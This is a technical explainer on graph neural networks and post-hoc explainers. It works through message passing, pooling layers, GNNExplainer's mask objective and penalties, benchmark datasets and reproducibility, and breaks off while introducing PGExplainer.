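# Explaining the predictions of graph neural networks, and why pooling layers are hard to explain

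## How a graph neural network reaches a prediction, and what counts as explaining it

A graph is a set of nodes joined in pairs by edges. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. In an online discussion, the nodes can be users, with an edge between two users if one replied to the other. Many graphs also have node features, a list of numbers for each node that encodes, for example, which chemical element an atom is. Other graphs have only nodes and edges. A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that computes a vector for each node from the node's features and its neighbours. It then uses these vectors to make a prediction, such as whether a molecule causes mutations or which topic a paper in a citation network belongs to.

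A trained GNN outputs a label and a probability, but not which atoms or bonds the label depended on. Explainers are methods that try to identify those atoms or bonds, and what they can recover depends on how the GNN computes the label from the graph.

### Message passing

Modern GNNs rest on one kind of layer, the message-passing layer. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, gave it its general form after noticing that at least eight existing models differed only in the functions they plugged into the same scheme. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, write a layer as three steps. If node i has the vector hᵢ and the set of neighbours N(i), the layer computes

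mᵢⱼ = MSG(hᵢ, hⱼ, rᵢⱼ) for every neighbour j,

Mᵢ = AGG({mᵢⱼ : j ∈ N(i)}),

hᵢ′ = UPDATE(Mᵢ, hᵢ).

The first line produces a message along each edge, where rᵢⱼ is the edge's type, such as a single or double bond. The second combines all messages that arrive at node i, usually by a sum, a mean or a maximum. The third merges the result with the node's old vector. Training adjusts the weights inside these functions. A node's vector after the last layer is its embedding.

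Suppose a graph has three nodes in a row, a–b–c, with one feature each, valued 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Each message is the neighbour's value, AGG sums the messages, and UPDATE adds the node's own value to that sum.

| Node | Feature | Sum of messages | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| b | 2 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 6 |
| c | 3 | 2 | 5 |

A second layer of the same kind turns 3, 6, 5 into 9, 14, 11. Node a's 9 is 3 + 6, and the 6 already includes c's feature, although no edge joins a and c. In general, the predictions of a k-layer GNN depend on nodes up to k hops from the target (Llorente, Boal and colleagues, 2026, *Parallelizing Node-Level Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*).

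Layers in practice do the same with vectors and trained weights. In the graph convolutional network (GCN), a common variant, each message is the neighbour's vector divided by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees (their numbers of neighbours). The layer sums the messages, multiplies the sum by a trained matrix and sets negative entries to zero.

### One label per node, or one per graph

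In node classification, the network labels individual nodes, often thousands in one large graph. It classifies each node from its embedding, so if the network has L layers, only the part of the graph within L steps of a node v can affect v's label. Ying and colleagues call this region, with its edges and features, the computation graph of v, and their explainer searches only there. An edge can be decisive for one node's label and irrelevant to another's, so each prediction needs its own explanation, even within one graph.

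Graph classification assigns one label to a whole graph, for instance "mutagenic" to a molecule. Graphs differ in size but the classifier needs an input of fixed length, so the network first condenses all the node embeddings into one vector. This step is called the readout, also known as flat or global pooling. Its result must not depend on the order in which the nodes are listed. For the embeddings 3, 6, 5 of the path a–b–c, the sum readout is 14, the mean is 4.67 and the maximum is 6.

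The choice of readout determines which graphs the classifier can still tell apart. According to *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018), a sum captures the full collection of vectors, a mean keeps only their proportions, and a maximum ignores how often each vector occurs. If a graph contains two separate copies of a–b–c, the mean is still 4.67 and the maximum still 6, but the sum doubles to 28. Some networks use an attention readout, which multiplies each embedding by a learned weight before summing. With any of these readouts, the label can depend on every node in the graph, however far apart the nodes are.

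### Pooling layers

A readout reduces all the nodes to one vector in a single step. Ying, Morris and colleagues (2018) objected in *Hierarchical Graph Representation Learning with Differentiable Pooling* that this ignores intermediate structure. A molecule, for example, has functional groups as well as atoms and bonds, but a network that only passes messages along edges never represents such a group as a unit. A pooling layer is meant to capture this intermediate structure. It sits between message-passing layers and replaces the graph with a smaller one, on which message passing continues. Researchers call this hierarchical pooling or coarsening, to distinguish it from the final readout, which still follows.

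Grattarola, Bianchi and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Pooling in Graph Neural Networks*, showed that more than thirty published pooling methods fit a scheme of three operations. Select assigns the nodes of the input graph to supernodes, which are the nodes of the smaller graph. Reduce computes a feature vector for each supernode from the nodes in it. Connect determines which supernodes share an edge, and with what weight. Select produces an assignment matrix C, whose entry in row i and column k is the strength with which node i belongs to supernode k. A node can belong to one supernode, to several, or to none. The readout is the extreme case, with a single supernode and no edges.

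The scheme is still standard. *Torch Geometric Pool* (Abate, Marisca and Bianchi, 2025), a software library of 20 hierarchical pooling methods, uses it and adds a fourth operation, lift, which copies supernode features back to the original nodes when the task requires a label for each node.

Pooling methods differ mostly in how they select the nodes of the smaller graph. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Pooling for Graph Neural Networks*, divide most of them into node clustering, which merges groups of nodes into new ones, and node dropping, which keeps some nodes and discards the rest.

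#### Clustering: DiffPool

DiffPool, the method of the 2018 paper on differentiable pooling, runs two GNNs side by side on the same graph, with adjacency matrix A (a table with a 1 for every pair of joined nodes and a 0 elsewhere) and features X. One GNN computes the embeddings Z. The other computes the assignment matrix C, and a softmax turns each of its rows into positive shares that add up to one. The smaller graph then has the features and adjacency matrix

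X' = CᵀZ, A' = CᵀAC.

Each supernode's vector is thus a weighted sum of node embeddings, and each entry of A' is the sum of the edges between two supernodes, weighted by membership. The designer sets the maximum number of supernodes in advance.

Suppose Z holds the values 3, 6 and 5 for the nodes of the path a–b–c, and C assigns a and b to the first supernode and c to the second. Then X' is 9 and 5. The two supernodes share an edge of weight 1, and the first also has a loop of weight 2, because A records the edge a–b once in each direction. If b instead belongs half to each supernode, X' becomes 6 and 8, and every entry of A' is 1, so the coarse graph is fully connected. DiffPool's soft assignments normally produce fully connected coarse graphs with weighted edges.

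The classification loss alone often fails to train the assignment GNN well, so Ying, Morris and colleagues added two penalties. One favours putting adjacent nodes in the same cluster. The other penalises the entropy of each row of C, which pushes each node towards a single cluster.

#### Node dropping: TopKPool and SAGPool

Gao and Ji (2019), in *Graph U-Nets*, introduced the simplest dropping method under the name gPool; software libraries and later papers call it TopKPool. It has one trainable vector p. The layer scores each node by projecting the node's vector onto p, keeps the k nodes with the highest scores, and multiplies their features by the score after squashing it to a number between 0 and 1:

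s = Xp/‖p‖, idx = the k highest entries of s, X' = X[idx] ⊙ sigmoid(s[idx]), A' = A[idx, idx].

Here ⊙ multiplies each kept node's features by that node's own factor, and A[idx, idx] is what remains of the adjacency matrix after deleting the rows and columns of the dropped nodes. The multiplication has a technical purpose. Keeping or dropping a node is an all-or-nothing step that yields no gradient, so without the factor training could not adjust p at all. (The squashing function varies: Torch Geometric Pool's *Hierarchical Graph Neural Networks with tgp*, a tutorial for the library, displays a tanh where Gao and Ji have a sigmoid.)

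With the values 3, 6, 5, p = 1 and k = 2, the scores equal the values. The layer keeps b and c, with features of about 5.99 and 4.97, and the edge between them. It drops node a, but a's feature is still part of b's value of 6 because message passing came first. Dropped nodes can therefore influence a prediction, which is one reason pooling is hard to explain. If training had produced p = −1, the scores would be −3, −6 and −5, and the layer would keep a and c, which no edge joins. To address such isolated nodes, Gao and Ji took the edges of the smaller graph from A², the matrix of two-step connections, which links a and c through the dropped node b.

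SAGPool, from Lee, Lee and Kang (2019), in *Self-Attention Graph Pooling*, replaces the projection by a small GNN:

s = σ(GNN(X, A)), X' = X[idx] ⊙ s[idx], A' = A[idx, idx],

where σ is an activation function such as tanh, and k now denotes the fraction of nodes to keep. Two nodes with identical vectors always receive identical scores in TopKPool, whereas in SAGPool their scores can differ if their neighbours differ. Lee and colleagues present this as the advantage of their method. The contrast is weaker in practice than on paper, since Gao and Ji place a GCN layer before each pooling layer, and the vectors that TopKPool scores already contain information about the neighbours.

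Dropping nodes takes much less memory. DiffPool's memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes, while TopKPool's grows with the number of nodes plus edges. But dropping nodes loses any information that the kept nodes have not already absorbed through message passing.

### What an explanation can consist of

*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reserves "interpretable" for models that people can understand directly, such as decision trees. Other models remain black boxes, and a separate technique has to explain their predictions after training. These post-hoc techniques, which include most GNN explainers, leave the trained network unchanged and use its inputs, outputs and sometimes its gradients and internal vectors.

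An instance-level explanation accounts for one prediction on one input. It can be a score for each node, edge or feature, or a subgraph, a small part of the input that the prediction mainly depended on. Which form makes sense depends on the data. Yuan and colleagues point out that when nodes have no features and only the structure determines the label, a score for a single node means little, and the natural unit is a substructure.

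Suppose a classifier labels the path a–b–c "high" because its sum readout, 14, is at least 10. Deleting the edge b–c changes the node values to 3, 3, 3 and the readout to 9, so the label flips. Deleting a–b instead gives 1, 5, 5 and a readout of 11, so the label stays. An explainer that scores edges should therefore rank b–c above a–b. The survey *Graph Learning* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of explanation. A factual explanation is a part of the graph that is enough to keep the prediction, and a counterfactual explanation is a smallest part whose change alters it. The edge b–c is both. In larger graphs, a factual explanation is often not a counterfactual one, because a network may have several sufficient reasons for one label, and removing any one of them leaves the label unchanged.

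Model-level explanations describe a whole class rather than a particular input. The explanation is usually a graph that an algorithm generates so that the network assigns it to the class with high confidence. For the toy network, if features may range from 1 to 3, the three-node path with the highest readout is 3–3–3, which scores 21. This path need not occur in the data, which is a known weakness of the approach. Yuan and colleagues warn that the generated patterns may not exist in the real world and may make no sense to people. Instance-level explanations are easier to read because they are pieces of real inputs, but a person has to inspect many of them to form a view of the model.

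At either level, an explanation is about the network. Llorente and colleagues stress that importance is specific to a model, so two networks with the same accuracy can have different correct explanations for the same molecule. If a network has learned to recognise mutagenic molecules by a chance pattern in the dataset, that pattern is the correct explanation, even if it makes no chemical sense.

Pooling layers add a second thing to explain. One can ask which parts of the input graph the final label depended on, and also why the pooling layer merged two atoms into one supernode or dropped a third. A good answer to one question may be useless for the other. In the TopKPool example, the layer dropped node a because its score was low (3, against 6 and 5), but this does not show how much a's feature contributed to the label through node b.

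### Datasets

Researchers test explainers on the same few datasets. For some, they generate synthetic graphs that contain a small planted pattern, called a motif, let the motif determine the label, and treat it as the correct explanation.

BA-Shapes is a single graph of 700 nodes for node classification. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues grew a random graph of 300 nodes by the Barabási–Albert method (hence "BA"), attached 80 five-node "houses" to it, and added some random edges. The four classes are the top, middle and bottom of a house, and everything outside the houses.

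Tree-Grid, from the same paper, attaches 80 three-by-three grids to a balanced binary tree, for a total of 1,231 nodes. It has two classes, and the planted motif is the grid.

BA-2Motifs is a graph classification dataset. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020), which introduced PGExplainer, attached a house motif to half of a set of Barabási–Albert graphs and a five-node cycle to the other half. Each graph's label is its motif type. The paper's text gives 800 graphs, but its table gives 1,000, the number used in later work. The graphs have about 25 nodes each and no informative features. The task is easy enough that a three-layer GNN classified every test graph correctly in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026).

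Mutagenicity contains 4,337 molecules labeled for their mutagenic effect on the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. The GNNExplainer paper and many later ones call it MUTAG, although the original MUTAG is a different set of 188 compounds. Chemists know that carbon rings with NH₂ or NO₂ groups are mutagenic. The PGExplainer paper counts only the NH₂ and NO₂ groups as the motif, because carbon rings occur in both classes. Non-mutagenic molecules have no motif, so explanations can be tested against a known answer only for the mutagenic class.

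Reddit-Binary has 2,000 graphs, each representing a Reddit discussion thread, with users as nodes and replies as edges. The labels separate question-and-answer forums from general discussion. The graphs have no planted motif, but Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues could compare explanations with the structure they expected. In question-and-answer threads, two or three experts typically reply to many people each, which creates a few hubs with many neighbours, while discussions tend to branch like trees.

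## Learning a mask for one prediction: GNNExplainer

Deleting edges one at a time was enough to explain the label of the path a–b–c, which has only two edges. In larger graphs, this can miss edges that matter only in combination. Ying and colleagues give the example of an edge that counts only if another path completes a cycle with it. Testing every combination takes too long, since M edges have 2ᴹ subsets, more than a million for 20 edges. Their method, GNNExplainer (2019), instead learns an edge mask, which gives each edge a number between 0 and 1 that scales its influence. Gradient descent adjusts the mask to preserve the network's original prediction while using as little of the graph as possible.

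### The objective

To explain the label of a node v, the mask only has to cover v's computation graph, because nothing outside it can affect the prediction. In the experiments of Ying and colleagues, this region had fewer than 100 nodes. Call it G_c, and its node features X_c. An explanation is a subgraph G_S of G_c with features X_S, and the best one of size at most K_M has the highest mutual information with the predicted label Y, that is, the largest value of

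H(Y) − H(Y | G_S, X_S).

H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a probability distribution is. It is zero if one class has probability 1 and largest if all classes are equally likely. The first term, H(Y), depends only on the trained network, which does not change, so it is the same for every candidate subgraph. Maximising the difference therefore amounts to minimising the second term, the conditional entropy, which is the uncertainty that remains when the network sees only G_S. The limit K_M keeps the explanation small. (Ying and colleagues describe K_M as a number of nodes and, a sentence later, as a number of edges.)

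Low entropy is not quite what a user wants, however. Suppose a network classifies a node as "yes" or "no" from two edges with masks m₁ and m₂, and its logit (the raw score that a sigmoid turns into the probability of "yes") is

z = 4m₁ + 0.5m₂ − 2.

With both edges, the logit is 2.5 and the probability of "yes" is 0.924. With edge 1 alone, the logit is 2 and the probability is 0.881. With neither edge, the logit is −2, so the network predicts "no" with probability 0.881. Entropy is the same in the last two cases because it depends on how certain the prediction is, not on which class is predicted. The objective as written therefore does not distinguish a subgraph that preserves the label from one that reverses it.

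The version that Ying and colleagues actually optimise does not have this problem. It replaces the conditional entropy with a cross-entropy,

loss = −log P(Y = y | masked graph),

where y is the class that the network predicted on the full graph. In the example the loss is 0.127 with edge 1 alone and 2.127 with neither edge. They present the change as a way to answer a slightly different question, why the network predicts a certain label. If the user sets y to some other class, the same procedure finds the parts of the graph that favour that class.

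### From subgraphs to a soft mask

Gradient descent cannot search over subgraphs directly, because each edge is either included or excluded. GNNExplainer therefore allows a fractional adjacency matrix A_S, with entries anywhere between 0 and the corresponding entry of A_c, the adjacency matrix of the computation graph. An edge with an entry of 0.3 has a weight of 0.3 in message passing, but it is unclear whether this represents a weaker message or a different graph.

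Ying and colleagues justify the relaxation by treating each entry as the probability that a random subgraph contains that edge, independently of the others. They then aim to minimise the average entropy over random subgraphs, E[H(Y | G_S)]. Estimating this average would take many runs of the network, so they instead run it once, on the average graph, and minimise H(Y | E[G_S]).

Ying and colleagues justify this swap with Jensen's inequality, which compares a function's value at an average with the average of its values. They assume convexity and call the new objective an upper bound on the old one, but for a convex function Jensen's inequality makes it a lower bound. In the two-edge example, the cross-entropy loss is convex in the masks. Suppose edge 2 is present and edge 1 has a mask of 0.5. The logit is 0.5 and the loss is 0.474. If edge 1 is instead included at random half the time, the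 logit is 2.5 with the edge and −1.5 without it, and the losses of 0.079 and 1.701 average 0.890. So a soft mask can have a low loss even though the subgraphs it is meant to represent have a much higher loss on average.

Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the convexity assumption fails for neural networks. They justify the method empirically, reporting that gradient descent with suitable penalties often reaches a local minimum that gives a good explanation. The gap between the two objectives disappears if every entry of the mask is 0 or 1, so it matters a good deal whether training produces such a mask.

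GNNExplainer keeps the mask's entries between 0 and 1 by training a matrix M of unrestricted numbers and applying a sigmoid σ to each one. The network receives A_c ⊙ σ(M), the adjacency matrix A_c with each edge multiplied by its mask value.

### Masking features

GNNExplainer also learns which node features matter. The feature mask F has one entry per feature, and all nodes share it, so it can show that the feature "nitrogen" matters in a molecule but not which nitrogen atom matters.

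The obvious way to mask a feature is to multiply it by 0, but this fails if 0 is itself informative. Suppose a feature records an atom's electric charge and the prediction depends on that charge being 0. Setting it to 0 changes nothing, so the feature looks irrelevant. GNNExplainer instead replaces a masked feature with a value drawn from the data:

X = Z + (X_S − Z) ⊙ F,

where Z is a random sample from the features' observed values. Where F is 1 the original value remains, and where F is 0 the sampled value takes its place. If the charge matters, the samples disturb the prediction and training pushes its entry in F up. At most K_F features may remain, and Ying and colleagues set K_F to 5 in all their experiments.

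### Penalties and the threshold

Cross-entropy alone gives no reason to drop a harmless edge, so GNNExplainer adds penalties. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, write the loss that most implementations use for the edge mask as

cross-entropy + α Σ ωᵢⱼ + β H(Ω),

H(Ω) = −(1/|E|) Σ [ωᵢⱼ log ωᵢⱼ + (1 − ωᵢⱼ) log(1 − ωᵢⱼ)],

where ωᵢⱼ is the mask value of the edge from i to j and |E| is the number of edges. The size penalty, with weight α, charges for every unit of mask. The entropy penalty, with weight β, is highest when entries are at one half, so it pushes them towards 0 or 1. (The summary of this loss in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) has the entropy term without its minus sign. Minimising that formula as printed would push entries towards one half.)

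Ying and colleagues used a size weight of 0.005 in every experiment. The popular PyTorch Geometric implementation (*Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.gnn_explainer*) has the same default and an entropy weight of 1. The two penalties scale differently because the size penalty is a sum over edges and the entropy penalty is an average. For an edge with a mask value of 0.7, the size penalty pushes the value down with a gradient of 0.005 in a graph of any size. The entropy penalty pushes it up with a gradient of 0.085 if the graph has 10 edges, but only 0.00085 if it has 1,000. The same settings can therefore push mask values towards 0 or 1 on small molecules but only shrink them on large graphs.

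The whole procedure for one prediction is as follows.

1. Fill M with small random numbers, so that every mask value starts near one half.
2. Run the trained network on the masked graph and compute the cross-entropy with the original label, plus the penalties.
3. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to M and F, and update both.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for 100 to 300 rounds in the original experiments.
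5. Remove edges whose mask value is below a threshold. What remains is the explanation.

For step 5, Ying and colleagues used the highest threshold that gave an explanation of size at least K_M, and kept all edges tied at that threshold. When explaining a node's label, they then kept only the connected piece that contained the node.

### How the size penalty decides the answer

The two-edge network shows the effect of the size penalty. Without the entropy penalty, the loss is −log σ(4m₁ + 0.5m₂ − 2) + α(m₁ + m₂). The table shows the masks that minimise this loss.

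| Size penalty α | Edge 1 | Edge 2 | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 0.924 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.900 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.881 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.750 |

An edge stays if its effect on the loss exceeds the penalty. It equals the edge's effect on the logit times 1 − p, where p is the current probability of the predicted class. With both edges present, edge 2's effect on the loss is 0.5 × 0.076 = 0.038, so both edges stay at a penalty of 0.02. At a penalty of 0.1, edge 2's effect is too small, and it remains too small as the mask shrinks, reaching only 0.060 at m₂ = 0. Its mask therefore goes to 0, and the probability falls from 0.924 to 0.881. Edge 1 stays because its effect is eight times as large.

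Both explanations describe the same network correctly. Edge 2 raises the probability of "yes" by only about four percentage points, and the penalty sets how large an effect must be for an edge to stay in the explanation. Because the user chooses the penalty, readers need to know its value to interpret the explanation. It is safer to run GNNExplainer with several penalties and note the value at which each edge drops out.

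A fixed penalty also shrinks masks more easily when the prediction is confident. If p is 0.999, an edge with an effect of 4 on the logit has its mask pushed up by a gradient of only 0.004. This is less than the default penalty of 0.005, so the mask shrinks until the network is less sure. At p = 0.9 the gradient would be 0.4, and the same edge would easily be kept. PyTorch Geometric recommends adjusting the penalty to the average number of neighbours in the dataset, especially if that number is higher than in the original experiments.

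### Class prototypes

Ying and colleagues also propose a way to summarise a whole class. They pick a reference node, the one whose embedding is closest to the class average, and explain it. They then explain other nodes of the class and align each explanation with the reference, using a matrix P that matches the nodes of one small graph to those of the other. P minimises

|PᵀA_vP − A*| + |PᵀX_v − X*|,

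where A_v and X_v belong to the explanation being aligned and A* and X* to the reference. The first term has the form of DiffPool's coarse adjacency matrix, with P as the assignment matrix. The entry-by-entry median of the aligned adjacency matrices is the prototype. They tried this with ten explanations per class, and for mutagenic molecules the prototype contained the NO₂ group. They consider the method a first step, since finding the largest subgraph that several graphs share is NP-hard, and neighbourhoods within a class vary.

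### The original experiments

Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on four synthetic datasets with planted motifs. Two of them, BA-Shapes and Tree-Grid, appeared in the previous section. BA-Community joins two BA-Shapes graphs, gives the nodes random features and has eight classes. Tree-Cycles attaches 80 six-node cycles to a binary tree. For each explained node, they treated motif edges as correct and all others as incorrect. They measured how well the mask values separated the two groups using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge has a higher value than a randomly chosen other edge. A random ranking scores 0.5.

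Ying and colleagues compared GNNExplainer with two baselines. GRAD scores each edge by the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the adjacency matrix. ATT uses attention weights, the learned factors by which some GNNs scale each neighbour's message, averaged over layers. ATT requires a network with attention, so they trained a separate one, and the ATT scores explain that model instead. An attention weight is also the same whichever node's prediction is being explained.

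GNNExplainer's scores in the table are those listed in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021), and the baselines' scores are from *DEGREE* (2023). The last column is from *DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer For Graph Neural Networks* (2023), which reran GNNExplainer with ten random seeds.

| Dataset | GRAD | ATT | GNNExplainer | GNNExplainer, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
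| BA-Shapes | 0.882 | 0.815 | 0.925 | 0.742 |
| BA-Community | 0.750 | 0.739 | 0.836 | 0.708 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.948 | 0.540 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.612 | 0.667 | 0.875 | 0.714 |

Ying and colleagues report that GNNExplainer's relative gain over the alternatives was 17.1% on average and up to 43.0% on Tree-Grid, the hardest dataset. The 17.1% is the mean of eight gains over the two baselines. The 43.0% compares GNNExplainer's score of 0.875 with the weaker baseline's 0.612; the gain over the stronger baseline is 31%. On BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles, GNNExplainer improved on plain gradients by only about 5%.

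The example explanations in the paper also relied on information that a user would not have. On the synthetic datasets, Ying and colleagues set K_M to the true size of the motif, so when GNNExplainer outlines a complete house, the correct answer determined the number of edges shown. They kept only one connected piece because they knew that all the correct explanations were connected. The AUCs are the stronger evidence because they are computed from the ranking of all edges and do not depend on K_M. On real data, where the right size is unknown, they set K_M to 10.

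For the real datasets, the evidence consists of examples. On Mutagenicity, the explanations showed carbon rings with NH₂ and NO₂ groups, and on Reddit-Binary they showed hubs for question-and-answer threads and trees for discussions. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* interprets similar output less favourably. In its example, GNNExplainer returned the carbon rings and only part of an NO₂ group, which the paper counts as a mistake because rings occur in both classes. Neither interpretation can be confirmed without knowing what the network had learned.

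### Masks that are not subgraphs

The mask is supposed to approximate a subgraph, but its values are often still far from 0 and 1 when training stops. Ying and colleagues used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001 for 100 to 300 rounds. Adam typically changes a parameter by at most about the learning rate per round, so an entry of M can change by roughly 0.3 over 300 rounds. A mask value that starts at 0.5 would then end between 0.43 and 0.57. With PyTorch Geometric's defaults, a rate of 0.01 and 100 rounds, the range is about 0.27 to 0.73. Such a mask can still rank the edges correctly, which is all that the AUC measures. But training minimises the cross-entropy on a graph with partially weighted edges, and the procedure never checks that the network gives the same label for the subgraph left after thresholding.

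Feature masks can be even less informative. *Zorro* (2021) measures how concentrated a mask is by its entropy, where lower is better. On Cora, a citation network whose node features record 1,433 words, GNNExplainer's feature mask had an entropy of 7.27 with all four types of GNN tested. This is the highest possible value, the natural logarithm of 1,433, so the mask gave every word practically the same weight.

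The explanation then depends heavily on the threshold. *Zorro* tried keeping the top 30% or the top 50% of the entries. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark of GNN explainers, kept every entry above the mask's mean. With that threshold, GNNExplainer's explanations for a GCN on Cora had a size of 108, a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.11, so they included everything they should have, along with a great deal that they shouldn't have. *Zorro*'s method, which chooses features and nodes directly and needs no threshold, produced explanations of size 45 with a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.19.

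### Restarts

GNNExplainer starts from a random mask, and different starts can lead to different explanations. In *GNNX-BENCH*, Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023) ran it three times on the same trained networks and kept the ten highest-scoring edges each time. They measured the overlap between runs as the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges in the two sets combined. On Mutagenicity the overlap was 0.46 to 0.47, so two runs typically shared about six of their ten edges. On IMDB-B, a set of dense graphs of actors who appeared in the same films, it was 0.18 to 0.19, or about three edges in ten. On AIDS, another set of molecules, it was 0.80. Kosan and colleagues found GNNExplainer the least stable of the five explainers they compared in this way, though its explanations preserved the prediction about equally well in every run. They conclude that many networks have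 several explanations of similar quality for one prediction.

Kosan and colleagues compared GNNExplainer's output for a GCN with its output for three other architectures on Mutagenicity and found an overlap of 0.42 to 0.43. This is barely lower than the overlap between two runs on the same GCN, so most of the apparent difference between architectures could be noise from restarting GNNExplainer.

The entropy penalty can cause this instability. In the two-edge network, with a size penalty of 0.05, an entropy weight of 1 and edge 1 starting at 0.5, the mask on edge 2 rises to 1 if it starts at 0.6 and falls to 0 if it starts at 0.4. Edge 1 ends at 1 in both cases. The entropy penalty pushes each entry toward whichever of 0 or 1 is closer, and for a weak edge this push outweighs the effect on the prediction. The edges to trust are therefore those that survive every restart, and a single run can't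 identify them.

In the reruns shown above, GNNExplainer's average AUC on Tree-Cycles was 0.540, close to chance, compared with 0.948 in the original paper. The standard deviation between seeds was only 0.017, so restarts alone cannot explain so large a drop. The more likely causes are the trained network and the explainer's settings, which both differ between papers. The same rerun found an AUC of 0.499 on BA-2Motifs.

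### Whole graphs, and many graphs

Explanations of node labels tend to be connected even without a rule that requires it. If an edge has no path to v left in the masked graph, no message from it reaches v. Keeping the edge then doesn't lower the cross-entropy, so the size penalty drives its mask down.

For graph classification, the mask covers the entire graph. The readout combines the embeddings of all nodes, so an edge anywhere can affect the label, and the explanation may consist of disconnected pieces. Ying and colleagues suggest keeping only the largest connected piece when a connected explanation makes sense, as with a functional group in chemistry. This can discard part of the true explanation. If a molecule has two NO₂ groups and the network relies on both, the largest piece contains only one.

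GNNExplainer also learns each mask from scratch, and the computing time for one prediction grows with the number of edges times the number of training rounds. *DEGREE* measured 0.43 to 0.78 seconds per explanation on the standard datasets. That is fast enough for a few predictions, but a million would take more than five days at half a second each. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, a review of explainers for drug research, calls this prohibitive for the large biological graphs that drug companies use. It also criticizes GNNExplainer because it can select edges that make no biological sense, though this is a fault of the explainer only if the network does not use those edges.

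### What the mask has to do with gradients

GNNExplainer needs hundreds of backward passes through the network, while GRAD needs one. He et al. proved that, under certain conditions, GNNExplainer mostly recovers the sign of what GRAD computes.

They consider a GNN that sums messages from neighbours and uses a logit z to assign a node v to one of two classes. Their first result is for a network with a single linear layer, where z is a sum of contributions, one from each neighbour. The mutual information is highest when the explanation contains exactly the edges with positive contributions, because adding a positive contribution or removing a negative one raises the logit.

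The second result holds for deeper networks as well. If increasing an edge's weight raises z at every weight between 0 and 1, the best mask value for that edge is 1. If increasing the weight always lowers z, the best value is 0. This is because a higher z means a higher probability of the predicted class and hence a lower loss, so the loss keeps falling until the mask value reaches the end of its range. The size of the gradient does not affect the best value. In the two-edge network the gradients are 4 and 0.5, both positive, so without a penalty both masks go to 1, even though one edge has eight times the influence of the other.

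He and colleagues tested this on graphs of 2,000 nodes, 10 red, 10 blue and the rest grey. A one-layer network learned to tell whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. For a node with more red neighbours, edges to blue neighbours are evidence against the label and edges to grey neighbours are irrelevant, but GNNExplainer gave both kinds a mask value near 0. They then built a simple rule, Positive Gradients, which gives an edge 1 if its gradient exceeds a small cutoff and 0 otherwise. The two methods' masks had an average cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means that two masks are proportional. For this experiment they raised GNNExplainer's learning rate to 0.5 to make sure it converged.

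The result also suggests a way to recover evidence against a label. With two classes, running GNNExplainer again with the other class as the target keeps the edges that the first run discarded. When He and colleagues subtracted the second mask from the first, the difference had a similarity of 0.974 with the raw gradients.

GNNExplainer matches Positive Gradients less closely on more complex networks. Their similarity was 0.847 for a four-layer network that predicts how many steps a node is from the nearest infected node. He and colleagues also trained three architectures with one to five layers on five node classification and three graph classification datasets, and again found that the two methods gave similar masks. GNNExplainer ignores the size of gradients, which they suggest may be why plain gradients beat it in some later benchmarks.

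Their second result requires the gradient to keep the same sign as the edge's weight varies. In their measurements, the sign changed for only a small percentage of edges in node classification, but for almost all edges in graph classification, so the theorem does not explain the similarity there. He and colleagues tentatively suggest that the penalties favour mask values of 0 and 1, and that the gradient at full weight may largely determine which of the two each edge gets. The proofs also treat one edge at a time, so they do not cover the case that motivated learning a mask, in which two edges matter only together.

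## Choosing another explainer for a single prediction

GNNExplainer learns a new mask for every prediction, can return different edges when restarted, and often produces mask values that do not correspond to an actual subgraph. Other explainers avoid some of these problems but usually need more computing time or deeper access to the network. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes black-box methods, which need only the network's inputs and outputs, from white-box methods, which also use its weights, gradients or embeddings. White-box methods cannot be used if, for example, a company offers the network only through a web interface.

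### Many predictions: PGExplainer

*Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* proposed PGExplainer for users who have thousands of predictions to explain. PGExplainer trains one small neural network to compute edge scores for all graphs, instead of learning a separate mask for each graph. For the edge between nodes i and j, this network takes the embeddings zᵢ and zⱼ from the trained GNN and returns a score ωᵢⱼ. To explain the label of a node v, it also takes z_v.

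The loss is the same cross-entropy that GNNExplainer uses, but PGExplainer computes it on randomly sampled graphs. Each edge receives the weight

êᵢⱼ = σ((log ε − log(1 − ε) + ωᵢⱼ)/τ),

where ε is a random number between 0 and 1, σ is the sigmoid and τ is a setting called the temperature. This is the concrete relaxation, a smooth substitute for tossing a coin that keeps the edge with probability σ(ω). If ω = 2, that probability is 0.881. At τ = 1, a draw of ε = 0.3 gives the edge a weight of 0.76, and ε = 0.1 gives 0.45. At τ = 0.1, the same draws give 1.00 and 0.12. A low temperature therefore brings the weights close to 0 or 1, but the formula still has a gradient, so training can adjust ω.

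GNNExplainer's soft masks can have a much lower loss than the subgraphs they represent. PGExplainer addresses this weakness by averaging the loss over sampled graphs, so at a low temperature it minimises approximately the subgraphs' average loss.

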